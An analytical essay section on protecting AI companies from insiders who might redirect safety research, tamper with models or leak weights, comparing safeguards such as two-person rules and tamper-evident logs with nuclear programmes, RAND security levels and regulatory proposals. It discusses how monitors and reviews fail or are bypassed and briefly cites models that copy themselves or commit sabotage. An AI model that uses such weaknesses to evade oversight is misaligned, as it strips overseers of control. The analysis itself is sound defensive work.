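A company can limit how much any one employee is able to do, even if it can't reliably tell which employees are dangerous and may not lawfully punish them for their beliefs. If the limits apply to everyone in a job, managers don't have to judge anyone's opinions. The same limits also help protect against theft, spying and serious mistakes by honest engineers. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, already recommended several of them to ordinary employers, including minimal access rights, separation of duties and records of what staff do online.

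### Six limits on one person's power

The table rates six common safeguards against three ways a successionist might do harm. The ratings are inferences, because nobody has tested these safeguards against a successionist.

| Safeguard | Redirected research | Altered models | Early release or a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Little help | Fewer people can make a change | Fewer people can copy the weights |
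| Separation of duties | Some help, if different people set priorities and judge results | Testers may find what a trainer did | The launch team can't approve its own launch |
| Two-person rule | Little help | Strong, if the second person understands the change | Strong against a leak, weaker against a launch that many people want |
| Tamper-evident records | Show who decided, but not why | Help to trace a change afterwards | May identify a leaker, but can't recover the weights |
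| Independent release review | No help | Some help, if reviewers test for hidden behaviour | Strong against a launch, no help against a leak |
| Reporting channels | Probably the best protection available | Some help, if a colleague notices | Some help, if the report comes in time |

Least access means giving people only the access their current work requires and withdrawing it when the work ends. It can't exclude people who need to handle the weights or change the training, including some of the company's most capable engineers. It also doesn't stop a manager from repeatedly turning down safety projects, since that requires no special access.

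Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, one group trains a model, another runs its safety tests, and a third approves its release. This offers little protection if all three groups answer to the same determined manager. AI agents also weaken it, because one employee with many agents can do the work of several teams. A company would have to divide the agents' permissions as carefully as it divides those of its staff.

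Tamper-evident records are logs that reveal whether someone has changed them. In one common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting logs from tampering, and also keeping records of a company's training data and its sources. Records rarely prevent harm, but investigators need them. In the Montes case, the military had destroyed some of the most useful flight records after six months.

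An insider who can read the investigators' files has a great advantage. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. They recommend especially close monitoring of people who know how an organisation protects itself. At an AI company, these people would include the security staff and the engineers who maintain the logs.

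In an independent review, people who don't gain from a launch decide whether it should go ahead, or at least make a formal recommendation. Reviewers can judge only the evidence they receive, and a successionist on the testing team could mislead them, so people outside that team should run some of the tests.

Reporting channels help most against redirected research, because a close colleague may be the only person who can tell a good reason for cancelling a project from a poor one. But colleagues often keep quiet. Bunn and Sagan describe a man who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about a possible holy war. The rules required staff to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. Police in Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, but Bunn and Sagan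 mention no harm to the plants.

### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action before anyone can carry it out. In the earlier example of 200 people who each had a 0.5 per cent chance of being willing to publish a model's weights, the chance that at least one was willing was 63 per cent. Under a two-person rule, a leak needs at least two willing people. If *p* is the chance that one person is willing and *n* is the number of people, the chance of having at least two is:

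1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

The chance that nobody is willing is 36.7 per cent, and the chance that exactly one person is willing is 36.9 per cent. The formula subtracts both from 100 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 26 per cent that two or more people are willing.

The two people must still find each other. If two of the 200 are willing and the company picks approvers at random, each request by one of them has a 1 in 199 chance of going to the other. An employee who can choose the approver has better odds, but must sound out colleagues to find a willing one, and nearly all of them would be unwilling.

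The rule also makes a short access list much more valuable. Cutting the list from 200 people to 50 lowers the chance that it includes at least one willing person from 63 to 22 per cent, and the chance that it includes at least two from 26 to under 3 per cent.

These figures assume that people make up their minds independently. In the earlier example of a belief that might spread among colleagues, the chance of at least one willing person was about 10 per cent. The chance of at least two is about the same, because if the belief spreads, the company will almost certainly have several willing people. They might also know one another already, since people who hold the belief openly can meet at events like Faggella's symposium.

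Insiders sometimes work together. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10 per cent of the crimes involved insider conspiracies. Yet when Bunn helped survey nuclear security experts from most countries with weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Two people can also be forced to cooperate. In 2004, the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast could be opened only by two managers working together. Robbers held both managers' families hostage and took £26 million.

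Careless approvers are probably a more common problem than accomplices. If approvers properly examine only one request in ten, a harmful change has a 90 per cent chance of passing without an accomplice. The risk grows as AI agents produce more work than people can read. Having an agent approve requests instead would not solve this, at least if the employee making the request could also instruct the agent.

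The rule must also be hard to bypass. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions in May 2025, but the company said someone got around it.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The United States has the longest experience of applying such safeguards where a single failure could be catastrophic. Its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Unlike the six safeguards above, the program assesses individuals, but it removes them mainly for conduct and fitness rather than opinions. It also operates alongside a division of authority. Abrams (1991) explains in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the navy's most sensitive posts were those whose holders could cause a launch "together with others".

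GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, describes how officials investigated candidates' backgrounds, checked their health and interviewed them, then continued to evaluate them for as long as they held the job. An official could suspend someone or remove them permanently. Removal was not a punishment, and the program encouraged people to step aside for a while if stress or illness might affect their judgement.

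The Pentagon still runs the program. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), received its latest listed amendment in 2022. All staff selected for the program undergo drug testing, and some also take random polygraphs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

Abrams gives the number of permanent removals for each year from 1975 to 1990. The table shows four of them.

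| Year | People in the program | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, officials removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20 per cent. The other reasons were courts martial and serious convictions, poor attitude, alcohol and negligence. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981, and finds no evidence that supervision had become lax.

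The figures show that an organisation can remove thousands of people a year from sensitive work and still function. At the 1990 rate, an AI company with 200 people who can access its weights would remove about six of them each year. Nobody knows how many disasters the program prevented, because nobody knows what the people it removed would have done. Officials would also have had none of the usual reasons to remove a successionist who was sober, diligent and cheerful.

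The program also missed people who were dangerous for more ordinary reasons. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or others. The program had certified all four as reliable, and recent reviews had found no problems. One, a missile technician, had a reputation among his peers for heavy drinking, an unauthorised handgun and talk of killing, but none of this reached his superiors. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. Abrams describes no misuse of a nuclear weapon in these cases. The other safeguards around the weapons may be part of the reason, but four cases are too few to show this.

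AI companies could usefully copy the right to step aside without penalty. An engineer who had become attached to a model, or who doubted they could bring themselves to shut it down, might then say so. This right would not remove someone determined to stay, but it would give honest employees a way out before they faced a difficult decision.

Pressure could weaken such a program when it matters most. By 1991 military rules described the Personnel Reliability Program as "a peacetime program" and warned that following its procedures in wartime might be impractical. A company that believed a rival was about to overtake it might also decide it had no time to follow its own rules.

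### Overconfidence in guarded organisations

Bunn and Sagan collected examples of failures at nuclear plants, armies, banks and other guarded organisations because they think managers can learn more from mistakes than from model procedures. They warn that organisations with carefully selected, elite staff tend to assume that only other organisations have a problem with insiders. AI companies seem likely to make the same assumption, because they hire a small number of very able people and often appeal to a shared mission.

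Bunn and Sagan cite the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she couldn't then claim to be secular, and two of the guards killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. But the officials' suggestion would have sorted guards by religion, and nearly all of those affected were presumably loyal. Requiring guards to work in pairs would have avoided that unfairness but would not have saved her, because the two men acted together.

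Good rules also do little if staff don't follow them. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a government inspector found in 2004 that the security contractor had for years told guards about mock attacks in advance. The guards had received top marks, and the contractor had earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Eight years later, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the same site and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking the alarms.

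Both failures could happen at an AI company. Staff who know when an audit is coming can prepare for it, so some tests of the safeguards should be unannounced and run by people with no stake in the result. If monitors flag far more activity than reviewers can examine, as they already do at Anthropic, reviewers may start to treat every alarm as false.

Bunn and Sagan also advise against relying on a single barrier. They cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they examined, without the usual inspections detecting it. If three independent safeguards each had a 70 per cent chance of stopping a harmful act, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.3³, or under 3 per cent. This calculation does not apply if the same problem can defeat all three, as when three reviews rely on the same falsified test result.

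### Where AI companies stand

In 2024 RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the levels to research insights. The table gives RAND's limits on what each kind of attacker could spend on one operation and some of the measures the later report adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures added for research insights |
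|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs spending up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, up to $10,000 | Access by role, protection for whistleblowers, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments, behavioural monitoring, spot checks |
| 4 | Leading state hackers with up to $10 million | Access only in pairs or teams, compulsory holidays, rotation of duties |
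| 5 | The top operations of the most capable states, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, but access in pairs or teams appears only at level 4. A company could therefore meet level 3 while letting one researcher open its most valuable insights alone. Compulsory holidays are a simple way to check on insiders, since a colleague who takes over the work for two weeks may notice something odd.

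Both RAND reports are about theft and leaks. They contain much less about a person who alters a model without stealing it, or who steers research in meetings. A successionist might prefer tampering to theft, but Banerjee and Aarne complain that no equivalent framework exists for protecting models from tampering.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models mentions tampering. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause that requires companies to "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves or commit sabotage. The Code applies only to companies that sign it, and others must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

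In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", the set of protections it had in place, and that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company doesn't seem to have announced a higher level of protection since then.

The statement doesn't mean Anthropic has no defence against insiders. Delaney and colleagues cite people who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example of sophisticated insiders. A successionist acting alone would lack that support, but one who was a senior engineer with years of experience with the company's systems might be sophisticated enough without it.

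OpenAI's safety framework says that safeguards must be robust to malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. That statement sets an aim without showing how close OpenAI is to achieving it. Companies have a legitimate reason to publish few details of their defences, because those details would help anyone trying to get past them.

### Confidential reports to regulators

Delaney and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check these defences without companies having to publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act already require companies to describe how they manage risks from the models they use internally. Under the proposal, companies would add a separate, confidential section on insiders and send it only to the regulator.

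Internal models deserve this attention because employees often have them well before outsiders do, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for about six weeks before the public heard of it in April 2026.

The confidential section would cover an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Evidence on motive would include background checks for high-risk jobs, breaches of security rules and the number of people the company had flagged. Evidence on opportunity would include how many people can use, retrain or copy each model, which actions need more than one person's approval, and how the defences performed when testers posed as insiders.

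Much of the evidence on opportunity is easy to count and doesn't measure what anyone believes. If a company reported that 200 people could copy its weights, a regulator could ask why the number wasn't 50. The number of people flagged is harder to interpret, because a low figure might mean that the staff are trustworthy or nobody is looking. Delaney and colleagues treat a low figure as reassuring, which is risky without evidence that the flags are accurate.

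The proposal would require companies to report every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermines the previous argument that a model is safe for internal use. Each report would also have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. The proposal acknowledges that reports can't replace safeguards and that their usefulness is limited by a regulator's ability to assess them. It focuses on harm insiders could do by using, stealing or altering internal models. A manager who quietly denied safety research the computing power it needed might leave no trace in the reported figures.

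### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Most of these safeguards depend on executives who could waive them. In September 2026, the largest AI companies promised two kinds of outside check.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

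On 29 September Donald Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

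Outside evaluators embedded in a company could make it harder for an executive to hide a bad test result. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing to a trial. METR published its disagreements with the company, which an employee might not have dared to do. However, the plan to verify how much computing power went to safety fell through. Evaluators can assess only what the company shows them, and an executive who can end the arrangement has some power over what they say.

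How much protection evaluators offer against such an executive therefore depends on their contract. It would help if they could report to the board or a regulator without asking permission, and if the company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed them. Without such terms, an executive who meant to release a dangerous model could dismiss the evaluators first.

The accord's board committee might be more useful because directors, unlike an evaluator, can overrule a chief executive. But a founder with enough votes could still replace the directors. An external auditor could reveal that someone had overridden a rule, but perhaps only after the release.

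Existing law may give a stronger check than either promise. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a company's safety plan but require the company to follow its plan. If the plan barred any one person from approving a release despite failed tests, an executive who did so alone could put the company in breach of the law. The company could still rewrite the plan or leave the rule out, so this works best if a careful leader adopts the rule before anyone wants to break it.

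### The cost in speed and openness

Every approval takes time. If staff made 1,000 sensitive requests a week and a proper check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 250 hours, the work of about six full-time reviewers. Checking 100,000 routine changes a week the same way would take more than 600 reviewers. A company that tried this would probably end up with approvers who clicked "yes" without reading, so it makes sense to require approval only for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as copying weights out of the company's systems or releasing a model after a failed test.

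Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints from level 3 onwards. At levels 4 and 5, security would change how the whole organisation works, with limits on travel, reviews of publications and, at level 4, a duty to report relationships. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense for a particular company. Some of the best researchers would presumably work elsewhere to avoid the constraints.

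Unpopular rules can also weaken security. Bunn and Sagan cite one estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or counterproductive, and recommend regularly looking for such rules and abolishing them. Staff tend to ignore senseless rules, and may then take the sensible ones less seriously. Disgruntled staff are also less likely to report something suspicious.

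Dividing research into compartments makes leaks less likely, but it also means that fewer colleagues can see why a manager cancelled a safety project or dismissed a worrying result. It may therefore help an insider who wants to redirect the research. As a compromise, a company could restrict the technical details while letting staff across the company see which safety projects managers have refused, who refused them and the reasons they gave.
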